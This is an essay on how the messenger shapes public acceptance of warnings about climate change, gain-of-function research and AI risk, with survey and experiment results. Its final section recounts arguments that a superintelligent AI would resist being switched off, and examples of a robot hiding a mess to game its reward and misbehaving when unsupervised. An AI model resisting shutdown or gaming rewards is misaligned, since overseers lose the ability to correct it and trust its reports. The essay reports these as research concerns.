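In the late 1990s, roughly half of Republicans and half of Democrats told the polling company Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun. By March 2026, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, the share was 82% among Democrats and 28% among Republicans, and another 36% of Republicans said the effects would never come.

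When Gallup asked about the cause of global warming in 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed pollution from human activities. In 2026 the shares were 90% and 28%. The gap grew from 20 points to 62, and the rise among Democrats accounts for 18 of the 42 extra points. Independents moved only from 59% to 65%. That belief rose among Democrats while falling among Republicans suggests that people were following party cues rather than responding to a general stigma on climate scientists.

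The Pew Research Center, another pollster, finds fewer people in both parties who blame human activity for climate change, probably because its respondents can say they are not sure. In March 2026, 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans blamed human activity, according to NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change*. The gap has been at least 46 points in every Pew survey since 2016. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans supported more federal action.

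### Whose cues did Republicans follow?

The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula think Republican voters became sceptical about climate change mostly in reaction to Democrats. In "Party Cues in the News", published in the *British Journal of Political Science*, they measured how often each party's politicians appeared in American news coverage of climate change, and compared this with opinion polls over time. Messages from Democrats were more common, and increases in them tended to come before increases in Republican scepticism. They found much less sign that Republican voters were following their own leaders in rejecting the science.

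This is more plausible than it may sound. The best-known advocate of climate action in the 2000s was Al Gore, whom Republicans had voted against for president. As late as 2008 the Republican candidate, John McCain, was promising to cap carbon emissions, so Republicans who followed their party's leader had little reason to become sceptics. If Merkley and Stecula are right, a politician who supports a warning can turn the other party's voters against it just by talking about it a lot.

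But Democrats talk about climate change most when they are trying to pass a law, and Republicans may have disliked the law rather than the people proposing it. The share of adults who told Gallup that humans were causing climate change was lowest, at 50%, in 2010, during the fight in Congress over a bill to cap emissions and just after a deep recession, when people had other worries. It is hard to separate these causes by comparing news coverage with polls.

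In 2014, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay directly tested whether disliking a remedy makes people doubt the problem. They showed people the same forecast of rising temperatures alongside different solutions. When the solution was regulation or a carbon tax, 22% of Republicans accepted the forecast, compared with 55% when it was green technology sold in a free market. Democrats' answers did not depend on the solution. Many Republicans therefore seem to have judged the science by the policies it would lead to, which doesn't require a cue from their party. But the experiment cannot show how much of the partisan gap, which took 25 years to open, is due to dislike of the remedies.

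Many activists and researchers blame climate denial on a long campaign by fossil fuel companies and conservative groups to spread doubt. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* on the subject, Merkley and Stecula reply that there is little evidence that the campaign reached the public directly and changed many minds. That may be true of voters, but it doesn't address officials. A company that wants to stop a carbon tax needs to persuade only a few dozen legislators, and it could succeed without any voter hearing its arguments. Industry may therefore have influenced how Republican politicians vote more than what Republican voters believe.

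Two other studies differ on how much political messages matter. Tesler's *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (2017) compared two subjects on which conservatives often reject a scientific consensus. Exposure to news was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution. A general distrust of science would not produce that difference, so political messages probably account for much of it. The econometrician Jan Magnus and his co-authors built a model of American climate opinion in which social pressure mattered much more than the media. When they simulated complete Republican control of the news, concern in Democratic counties rose slightly. Both findings can be right if leaders start a division and neighbours keep it going.

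### Climate policy since 2021

American climate policy has changed with the party in power. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement, Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump left again. Legislation has been partly reversed too. The Inflation Reduction Act, the largest American climate law, passed in 2022 without any Republican votes, and in July 2025 a Republican Congress phased out many of its tax credits early. According to Insurance Journal, Trump's second administration has also quickly reversed policies from before Biden's presidency.

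Partisan support got the law passed after years of seeking agreement between the parties had failed. The money spent before 2025 also paid for construction that is still standing. But for a hazard that needs decades of steady effort, a weaker policy that both parties will keep is better than a stronger one that lasts three years.

### Gain-of-function research before COVID-19

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily or causing worse disease. Scientists do it to learn which natural strains might become dangerous and to prepare vaccines. The worry is that an altered pathogen could escape.

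This worry is much older than COVID-19. In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, describes what followed. Researchers studying the virus voluntarily stopped work until January 2013, and the government published new rules the next month. In October 2014 the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. Its science office issued guidance for a new review system in January 2017, days before Trump took office. Trump's health department adopted a similar system that December and lifted the pause. Lynn Klotz and Greg Koblentz, of a working group at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, thought the principles were reasonable but the review process was too weak.

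Scientists argued bitterly about this, but the two parties did not. The review system passed from a Democratic administration to a Republican one, and the public hardly noticed.

### The laboratory-leak claim

People who say that COVID-19 came from a laboratory may mean that a researcher caught a natural virus while collecting or storing it, that a virus altered by scientists escaped, or that someone built a weapon, among other things. Only the second would be an accident of gain-of-function research, and the danger of that research does not depend on whether such an accident happened in Wuhan.

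On 19 February 2020, *The Lancet* published a letter from 27 scientists who condemned "conspiracy theories" that COVID-19 did not have a natural origin. The phrase covered all three versions. Peter Daszak, who organized the letter, ran the EcoHealth Alliance, which had passed American research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The signatories declared no competing interests, and the journal published a fuller disclosure from Daszak in June 2021.

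The *Lancet* letter appeared ten weeks before Trump first said, on 30 April, that he had seen convincing evidence for a laboratory origin, so he cannot be the reason for the letter. A Republican senator, Tom Cotton, had already raised the possibility, but the early dismissal looks more like boundary work by scientists defending Chinese colleagues and, in Daszak's case, his own field. Trump's endorsement then gave other scientists a new reason to avoid the idea. Alina Chan, a molecular biologist who thought a laboratory origin deserved investigation, told NBC News in 2021 that people had been afraid of being associated with Trump and of becoming a tool for racists.

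In May 2021, four months after Trump left office, *Science* published a letter in which Chan and 17 other scientists asked for a proper investigation and said that both a natural and a laboratory origin remained viable. Biden ordered a 90-day intelligence review within two weeks, and Facebook stopped removing posts that called the virus man-made. The published evidence had hardly changed since the previous year, so the timing suggests that the association with Trump had been holding people back. But the signers may also have been responding to a joint study by the World Health Organization and China, which in March 2021 had called a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely". They thought the study had not given that possibility balanced consideration.

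Not all of the signers believed the virus had leaked from a lab. One of them, Michael Worobey, later published some of the main evidence that the pandemic began at a Wuhan animal market. He could sign because the letter was only a call for an investigation and did not commit signers to a conclusion.

American intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus that causes COVID-19 came from a laboratory. In August 2021 four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin with low confidence, the FBI favoured a laboratory with moderate confidence, and three others were undecided. The Energy Department moved to the laboratory side in 2023 and the CIA in January 2025, both with low confidence. The agencies agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, and in 2021 most thought that it probably had not been genetically engineered. "Unproven" would have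 been a fairer word than "unsupported" in the title of Fierce Biotech's May 2025 article, *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory*, because three agencies leaned towards the theory by then.

The year of reluctance probably led to less lost evidence than one might expect, because the Chinese government controlled the samples and laboratory records and was unlikely to share them with anyone. It did more damage to the reputation of scientists, who had told the public that an open question was settled.

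### From the 2024 rules to the 2025 order

The Biden administration tightened the rules on pathogen research in May 2024. According to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the pandemic and concern about American-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan prompted the change. A Democratic government therefore acted on part of the worry, although its supporters still mostly associated the laboratory-leak claim with Trump. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had criticized earlier policy for years and had signed the *Science* letter, gave the rules an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He regretted that the public would get little detail about risky projects.

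Those rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump signed an order that gave his science office 120 days to revise or replace them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), blames the Biden administration for allowing dangerous research with too little oversight. Despite this criticism of Democrats, specialists who had long wanted stricter control did not reject the order on partisan grounds. Lipsitch supported it cautiously, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported, and NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* placed it in a bipartisan tradition but warned that it threatened crucial research.

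Agencies had to stop funding suspect projects before anyone had written the new rules. In July 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) suspended more than 40 awards, and the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. An NIH official had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an odd disease to dominate a list inspired by fear of another pandemic. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the agency also halted some research on antibodies.

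The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. It bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Research meets that definition if it could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, changing which hosts it infects or recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules and have nothing to do with Wuhan.

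Work that only "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes goes to a new review body instead. Before applying, a researcher therefore has to state in writing whether an experiment carries a substantial risk or merely a possible one. A laboratory that fails to recognize and report dangerous work can lose its grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. Earlier policies relied partly on lists of pathogens, which were easier to apply but missed anything not listed.

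Lipsitch thought the result could be anything from too permissive to too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told reporters that the aim was to chill all research on infectious disease. ASM, the microbiologists' professional society, made a narrower complaint. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that it wanted the government to fund safer facilities and training rather than prohibit work that could help detect and treat disease.

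The dispute over Wuhan seems to have shaped the foreign provisions most. Agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a "country of concern", however harmless the organism. Designing a pathogen purely on a computer is allowed unless a listed foreign institution or person takes part, though the software would be no less dangerous if only Americans used it. Rivalry with China would explain some of this even without COVID-19. The policy's vagueness is harder to blame on partisanship, because administrations of both parties have struggled to define dangerous research since 2011.

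### Does the policy outlast the government?

The record on gain-of-function research is better than the record on climate change, at least so far.

| Measure | President | What the next government did |
|---|---|---|
| Funding pause, October 2014 | Obama | Trump's lifted it in December 2017 |
| Guidance on reviewing experiments, January 2017 | Obama | Trump's adopted a system based on it |
| Wider rules, May 2024 | Biden | Trump's ordered a replacement the day before they were due to start |
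| Funding ban, July 2026 | Trump | No change of government yet |

Each administration since 2014 has kept some form of special oversight, but after COVID-19 administrations became less willing to keep a predecessor's rules. The Trump administration built on Obama's guidance in 2017, but in 2025 it discarded rules that universities had spent a year preparing for, even though those rules served much the same purpose as its own. Laboratories then went 14 months without a settled policy. In late November 2026, after the 120-day deadline for guidance had passed, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* list of regulatory changes still showed the NIH's guidance as pending, and the flagged projects remained on hold.

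A Democratic president could replace the 2026 ban as easily as Trump replaced the 2024 rules. In July 2025 a member of the House introduced a bill to write the order into law (LegiPlex, *US Federal House Bill HB4729*, 2025). The administration concedes that it would need a statute to stop dangerous research that receives no federal money. The fate of the Inflation Reduction Act suggests that a statute passed by one party would give only modest protection against reversal.

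But Democrats have less reason to abandon concern about laboratory safety than Republicans had to abandon concern about climate change. Democrats had tightened the rules themselves, and many of the scientists they listen to had asked for it. Trump became associated mainly with a claim about how one pandemic began, and a person can reject that claim and still want safer laboratories. Someone who denies that the climate is warming, by contrast, has no reason to want emissions cut.

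Lower-profile biosafety measures have continued with less trouble. In August 2026, after six regional listening sessions, NIH published its *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft that would extend its old guidelines on genetic engineering to all biological hazards and cut paperwork for low-risk work. Rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could help someone build a pathogen, have also survived the change of president. According to Harvard Medical School, the earlier requirements stay in force until their replacement takes full effect, and from July 2027 laboratories will have to buy from suppliers that comply with the new standard.

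## Do experiments show that the messenger changes how a warning is received?

In the disputes over climate change and COVID-19, the evidence, the proposed policies and the people speaking all changed together, but experimenters can change one at a time. Their results suggest that the messenger usually makes some difference, though seldom a large one, and that people still respond to arguments from sources they have reason to distrust. For AI safety, the most useful experiment would tell only some participants that effective altruists support a proposal, but nobody seems to have run it.

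### Activists people dislike

Bashir, Lockwood and colleagues (2013), in *The Ironic Impact of Activists*, ran five studies on attitudes to feminists and environmentalists. They found that negative stereotypes of these activists made people less willing to associate with them or adopt the behaviour they promoted. In one comparison, quoted in Jezebel's *Nobody Likes Feminists or Environmentalists*, participants felt less motivated to protect the environment when the advocate was a "typical" environmentalist than when the advocate was an "atypical" one or was not described in either way. The atypical advocate was also an environmentalist, so the stereotype apparently put people off more than the affiliation did. According to The Psychologist, the researchers suspected that visible zeal was part of the problem. Some stereotypes of activists are positive, however, and SPSP, a society of social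 psychologists, reports that stereotypes vary with the group an activist comes from.

An advocate's conduct also affects how people respond. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) asked people about protests in six experiments, which had 3,399 participants in all, according to the psychology blog Psyciencia. Three of the experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to a plan before collecting the data. People supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalized property, whether it campaigned for animal rights, against Donald Trump or against abortion. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the cause itself less.

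Blocking a road has no bearing on whether farm animals suffer, so this is a fairly pure case of messengers making people less receptive to their message. The effect was also largely independent of people's politics, which is what we would expect if it came from stigma rather than a party cue.

### Radicals and moderates in one movement

A movement's radicals may damage the reputation of its moderates, or they may make the moderates look reasonable by comparison. Social scientists call either result a radical flank effect.

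Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested whether a radical group raises or lowers support for a moderate one in experiments with 2,772 people. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a moderate group, which was always described the same way. The experimenters varied whether the first group had a radical agenda, radical tactics, both or neither. In an experiment on animal rights, the radical agenda was to end all eating and use of animals, and the radical tactics included dousing streets with blood and entrails. In an experiment on climate change, the radical agenda was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the radical activists threw stones and bottles at the cars of fossil fuel companies' employees.

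Radical tactics by the first group raised average support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment, which used a longer scale. Both gains are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. In the animal rights experiment, the tactics lowered the radicals' own average by 0.95 points, about four times the moderates' gain. A radical agenda also made people like the radicals much less, but it had no measurable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment.

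This may seem to contradict the finding that extreme protests damage a cause, which came from a paper Willer and Feinberg also worked on. The two findings could both be true if people who dislike a protest turn against the cause when the protesters are its only representatives, but support its moderates when there are some. Simpson and colleagues found no sign that radical tactics reduced support for climate policy in general.

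Other tests have had less consistent results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran two experiments using fake newspaper articles about protests, one over catering at a British university (485 participants) and one over fracking in the United States (455). A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British experiment, but in the American one it lowered support for the radicals instead.

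Much of AI safety's radical wing has a radical agenda, such as a worldwide halt to building more powerful AI, but uses ordinary tactics such as books, open letters and peaceful protests. Judging by Simpson and colleagues' results, it should neither help nor hurt the moderates much. But they acknowledge that their design favoured the moderates, because people compared the two groups within minutes. They also expect the benefit to moderates to shrink if a movement's opponents persuade the public that its factions are one group. Calling everyone who worries about AI an effective altruist could have that effect.

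### Party cues against policy content

In classic experiments from 2003, Geoffrey Cohen gave strongly partisan students a news report about a generous or a stringent welfare policy and told them which party supported it. Their opinions of the policy depended more on the party supporting it than on how generous it was.

Cohen's studies each had only 28 to 79 students, all from the ideological extremes. In the online appendix to *Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate*, Bullock (2011) compares Cohen's results with those of other published experiments and of two much larger experiments of his own on health care. Among the other researchers, Berinsky asked Americans about military intervention in South Korea, and Slothuus and de Vreese asked Danes about care for the elderly and a trade agreement. The percentages below are shares of the whole opinion scale, so moving one step on a five-point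 scale counts as 25%.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of party cues | Effect of policy content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | 28–79 students per study | 25–43% | 15–21% |
| Berinsky | 4,019 US adults | 12–22% | 5–12% |
| Slothuus and de Vreese | 925 Danish adults | 13–20% | Not measured |
| Bullock | 2,473 and 3,713 US adults | 9–11% | 21–28% |

Berinsky's cue was unusually strong because both parties switched from opposing the intervention to supporting it. In Bullock's experiments, the content of the policy mattered more than twice as much as the parties' positions, whereas Cohen found that the parties' positions mattered more.

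Bullock's participants were less extreme than Cohen's students and read much more about the policy, which took up ten of the 16 paragraphs in Bullock's article but only one or two paragraphs in Cohen's. The extra information probably explains part of the difference in results. In two large experiments, Tappin and Mckay (2026), *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found that giving people information about a policy weakens the influence of party cues, while getting them to think harder does not. This is only mildly encouraging for advocates of a technical bill, since few voters will read ten paragraphs about it.

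Supporters of a political leader can still be persuaded by arguments the leader opposes. In September 2021, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand surveyed more than 5,000 people who had voted for Trump or Biden, asking each about five of 24 issues. Some learned their leader's position, some read an argument against it, some saw both and some saw neither. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy), Tappin and Rand report that people moved towards their leader's position when they learned it, but that the opposing argument moved them about as much whether or not they knew their leader disagreed with it. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reproduced the results in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, and the results held up under several further checks.

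Accusing a source of bias may reduce its influence more than taking the opposite position does. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to correct a misconception that each of them held. Some people first read a short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party. They argued back more, and the chatbot's persuasive effect fell by 28%, though most of it remained. A political attack on effective altruism resembles this message more than it resembles a leader's stand on a bill, because it targets the people making the argument. However, people may react differently to an accusation against humans than to one against a chatbot.

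Party cues may shift opinion more or less on AI than on the issues tested in these experiments. Tappin (2023), in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, studied 34 American policy issues and found that the effect of a cue varies greatly between issues. He estimated that this variation is equal to between a third and two-thirds of all the variation among published studies, so the average effect across welfare, tariffs and health care is a poor predictor of the effect on AI.

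People can also split over a risk without any cue from a politician. In experiments on nanotechnology by Dan Kahan and colleagues, people who read identical information about risks and benefits divided by cultural outlook. Those with egalitarian values tended to see more danger in the technology, and those who favoured commerce and individual freedom tended to see more benefit. The difference came from the readers, so disagreement over a warning is not necessarily the fault of the people who gave it.

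### Scientists who take sides

Scientists often fear that they will lose the public's trust if they engage in advocacy. To test whether this happens, John Kotcher and colleagues showed a nationally representative sample of American adults Facebook posts by a fictional climate scientist. PsyPost (2017) reports that five of the six posts did not harm his credibility or that of his colleagues. *Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility* (dana1981, 2017) reports that he could call for a strong effort against climate change, and even for some more specific measures, without losing credibility. The exception was a call for more nuclear power stations. People seem to have objected more to nuclear power than to a scientist recommending a policy.

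The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the result in a commentary on the study but warned colleagues not to treat it as permission to say anything they liked, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

Endorsing a politician is riskier. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and Zhang (2023) later told some participants about it in a survey experiment with 4,260 responses. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement thought *Nature* less well informed and more biased, and were less willing to turn to it for information about the pandemic. Their trust in scientists in general also fell, although Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, describe that fall as considerably smaller. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and the endorsement had little effect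 on participants' views of the candidates.

*Nature* therefore lost trust on one side, gained almost none on the other and did little to help Biden. Scientists who had no part in the decision also lost some trust, which is a mild form of stigma by association. The two experiments differ in more than one way, since *Nature* is a real journal and Kotcher's scientist was a fictional man participants knew nothing else about. Still, a scientist worried about AI would probably lose less trust by supporting a bill than by supporting a candidate.

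### Warnings about AI

Most experiments on AI risk have varied the warning and not the person giving it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, by showing people different accounts of AI's risks. Their three online experiments had over 10,000 American and British participants, according to DIZH, a digital research programme of Zurich's universities. People who had read dramatic warnings remained just as concerned about present problems. Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones, the University of Zurich reported. However, the experiments measured concern and not the division of legislators' time or research money, which are more limited than concern.

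A warning can also worry people without leading them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have not produced a lasting public campaign, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot picture how it would affect them personally. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

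People may not need to share the fear of catastrophe to support policies against it. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) asked about six measures, including government tests of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Respondents supported the measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If that holds more widely, a legislator could adopt much of the AI safety agenda without endorsing the belief in catastrophic risk that makes its founders look strange. However, agreeing with a policy in a survey doesn't commit respondents to anything, and people often agree with rules that sound sensible.

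### Testing the label

Rethink Priorities, a research organization that works closely with the effective altruism movement, has come closest to testing how people respond to the movement's labels. It showed about 1,200 British adults the names and descriptions of several causes and ideas, and asked them to rate how much they liked each on a seven-point scale. AI safety scored 6.00 and global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95. Effective giving scored 5.65, effective altruism and action on climate change scored close to that, and longtermism scored lowest at 4.75. Rethink Priorities estimates that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism.

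A separate study of about 2,100 Americans helps explain longtermism's low score. One group saw only the names, another only the descriptions, and a third both. Longtermism did badly in all three groups, so people disliked the idea as well as the word. Rethink Priorities had described it as concern for a future "hundreds or thousands of years away", which may have seemed remote. Other descriptions might do better.

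Most of the other names were less popular alone than with a description, mainly because more people gave a neutral answer. They probably didn't know what the names meant. The British participants, who did see a description, liked effective altruism on the whole. But these studies took place before the administration's attack in September 2026, and opponents can easily shape how people see a name that means little to them.

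People are evidently poor at predicting such reactions. Rethink Priorities asked users of Manifold, a prediction-market website, to forecast six of its results, and they got four wrong. They gave a 67% chance that the British would prefer effective altruism to global catastrophic risk reduction, and a 72% chance that the British would prefer effective giving to AI safety.

A label's popularity score cannot show how the label affects people's views of something it is attached to. A voter who likes AI safety and has no strong view of effective altruism might still distrust an AI bill on learning that effective altruists wrote it, or might not care. In the American study, Rethink Priorities tested different names for the same description, but it compared "global catastrophic risk reduction" with "existential risk reduction" and "effective giving" with "high impact giving", and did not attach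 effective altruism's name to an AI proposal.

Other surveys have studied related questions but don't isolate the effect of the messenger. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. The statements differed in content, so voters may have been responding to what was said rather than who said it. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment that told some people about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans, then asked whether governments should halt powerful AI. Because the experiment varied which party had misused AI, it doesn't show how a party's endorsement of AI regulation affects support for it.

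The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could describe the same AI bill to everyone, telling some people that its supporters were AI scientists, others that they were effective altruists and others that they were "doomers" (a mocking name for people who expect AI to cause catastrophe), and naming no supporters to the rest. If the label had an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, the size of the radical flank effect, they would need about 800 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting it. Four versions would take 3,200 people, fewer than Bullock used in one experiment. To test whether a president's attack makes the label more harmful, researchers would have to measure the label's effect with and without the attack. Detecting a difference of 0.14 standard deviations between those two effects would take about four times as many people.

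No one has run this experiment yet, but related ones suggest that the label alone would only slightly reduce the general public's support for an AI proposal, because the label means little to most people. It could reduce support more among Republicans who have heard their leaders attack it. The 28% loss in the ChatGPT experiment is a reasonable first guess at the size of that drop, though that experiment involved a different messenger and subject.

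### From survey answers to decisions

Nearly all these experiments record what members of the public think within minutes of reading something. *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* notes that a large effect would matter much less if most of it vanished ten minutes after the survey. Some effects may also take time to appear. In one experiment that Bullock lists, a bipartisan endorsement of a candidate had no effect at first but had shifted voting intentions by 12–16% two weeks later.

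Funders and lawmakers differ from survey participants in two ways that have opposite effects. They usually know more about a proposal than the public does, so on Tappin and Mckay's results, party cues should change their minds less. But colleagues, donors and opponents will remember their decision, so a senator may privately think a warning is sound and still vote against the bill. Scientists face similar pressure, which experiments on the public cannot measure. Kotcher found that the public tolerated most advocacy, but he told Eos in *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* that the culture of science puts a lot of pressure on researchers to avoid it.

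There is less evidence on legislators themselves. *How new issues become polarized* combines a survey of 129 American state legislators with case studies of early AI policy. It reports broad support for AI regulation in both parties, even for supposedly controversial kinds, and attributes this partly to the fact that party cues on AI were not yet established.

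## How did AI researchers respond to a concern raised by outsiders?

AI researchers have been hearing from the founders of AI safety for about 25 years, whereas state legislators have had only a few years to form a view of it. Most researchers ignored or dismissed the founders' warning until about 2014. Many now accept it, although they disagree about how much it matters. The founders' community still funds and staffs much of the AI safety field.

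### The first institutes

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines would start an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Good had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, which gave the idea a respectable start, but few computer scientists pursued it. Eliezer Yudkowsky did, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion. In 2003 Nick Bostrom described an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up the Earth to make them. The AI doesn't hate people, but it uses their atoms as material. Two years later Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute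 at Oxford.

Yudkowsky was self-taught and Bostrom was a philosopher, so neither had much standing among AI researchers. Yudkowsky also wrote a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, and many prominent safety researchers say his writings helped draw them into the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. (Transformer is an online publication about AI, funded mainly by Coefficient Giving.) David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered this kind of work "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. This is fairly direct testimony that the messengers put scientists off, though it comes from two people looking back.

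The rationalist community began in about 2006 with a blog called Overcoming Bias, according to *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026). Effective altruists took up AI safety in the following decade. Transformer notes that they now dominate the field, although they are only a small part of global health and animal welfare work. One reason is that they started when hardly anyone else would fund the research. Mainstream scientists avoided the subject, and so helped create the association between AI safety and effective altruism that some of them later objected to.

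### The panel of 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the field's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, nearly all of them established AI researchers and none from the Singularity Institute or Bostrom's institute.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. One subgroup suggested telling outsiders how unlikely the radical outcomes were and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, attributed the worry to the public, futurists and science fiction. They named Ray Kurzweil and Isaac Asimov, but not Yudkowsky or Bostrom, who had argued the case more carefully.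 The National Research Council's committee had treated the stranger dangers of nanotechnology in much the same way three years earlier.

The panel was more open-minded than its reputation suggests. Its members agreed that scientists should look for better ways to understand and verify what complex systems might do, and some wanted technical work on how likely an intelligence explosion was. They also worried that criminals and hostile governments would use AI to write malware that learned about its victims. Their scepticism had a reasonable basis, since AI had progressed slowly for decades and disappointed many of the people working on it.

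Bart Selman, the co-chair, later wrote in a set of slides that the warnings "came from outside AI" and that people had found them alarmist and perhaps overhyped (Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*). So researchers doubted the warnings partly because of their source, but also because of the state of the technology.

### From superintelligence to cleaning robots

Selman reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds within five years of the panel. He thought the main reason was that machines were beginning to see and hear, after more than 50 years of research, so researchers could connect perception to the planning and reasoning methods they already had. This is evidence that researchers changed their minds because of progress in the technology, rather than because more reputable people were raising the concern.

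But people in a better position to be heard raised the concern at the same time. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that an AI much more capable than people would tend to seek resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any final goal. The AI's makers might therefore get only one chance to choose its goal correctly. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk publicly shared the worry, as did Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook.

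In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, brought academics and industry researchers together in Puerto Rico. The resulting open letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. Like the 2021 letter on the origin of COVID-19, it asked for research without committing anyone to a conclusion. Thousands signed, including Horvitz and Selman. But that same year Andrew Ng, who had also sat on the 2009 panel, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

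"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) turned the concern into ordinary machine learning. Its six authors, who included Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They described five ways in which a cleaning robot might go wrong:

- It knocks over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter.
- It covers up a mess instead of cleaning it, because its reward depends on seeing no mess.
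- It behaves badly when unsupervised, because people can't check everything it does.
- It tries out something dangerous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It applies habits learned in an office to a factory, where they are unsafe.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) described research problems that a graduate student could run experiments on with the systems of the time. It said that people could usually discuss accidents without raising extreme scenarios, and that raising them tended to make the discussion speculative.

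This apparent narrowing differs from what happened to nanotechnology. Someone who stops a robot from cheating on its reward is working on a small version of Bostrom's problem, and the solution may carry over to much stronger systems, whereas a toxicologist who tests carbon nanotubes on mice learns nothing about self-copying machines. The paper also provided a list of safety research that someone could start immediately, which Drexler admitted his own field lacked.

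### The extinction statement and Bengio

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. They are two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the method behind modern AI. The third, Yann LeCun, did not sign and has called such fears ridiculous. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, which made some critics more suspicious of the statement.

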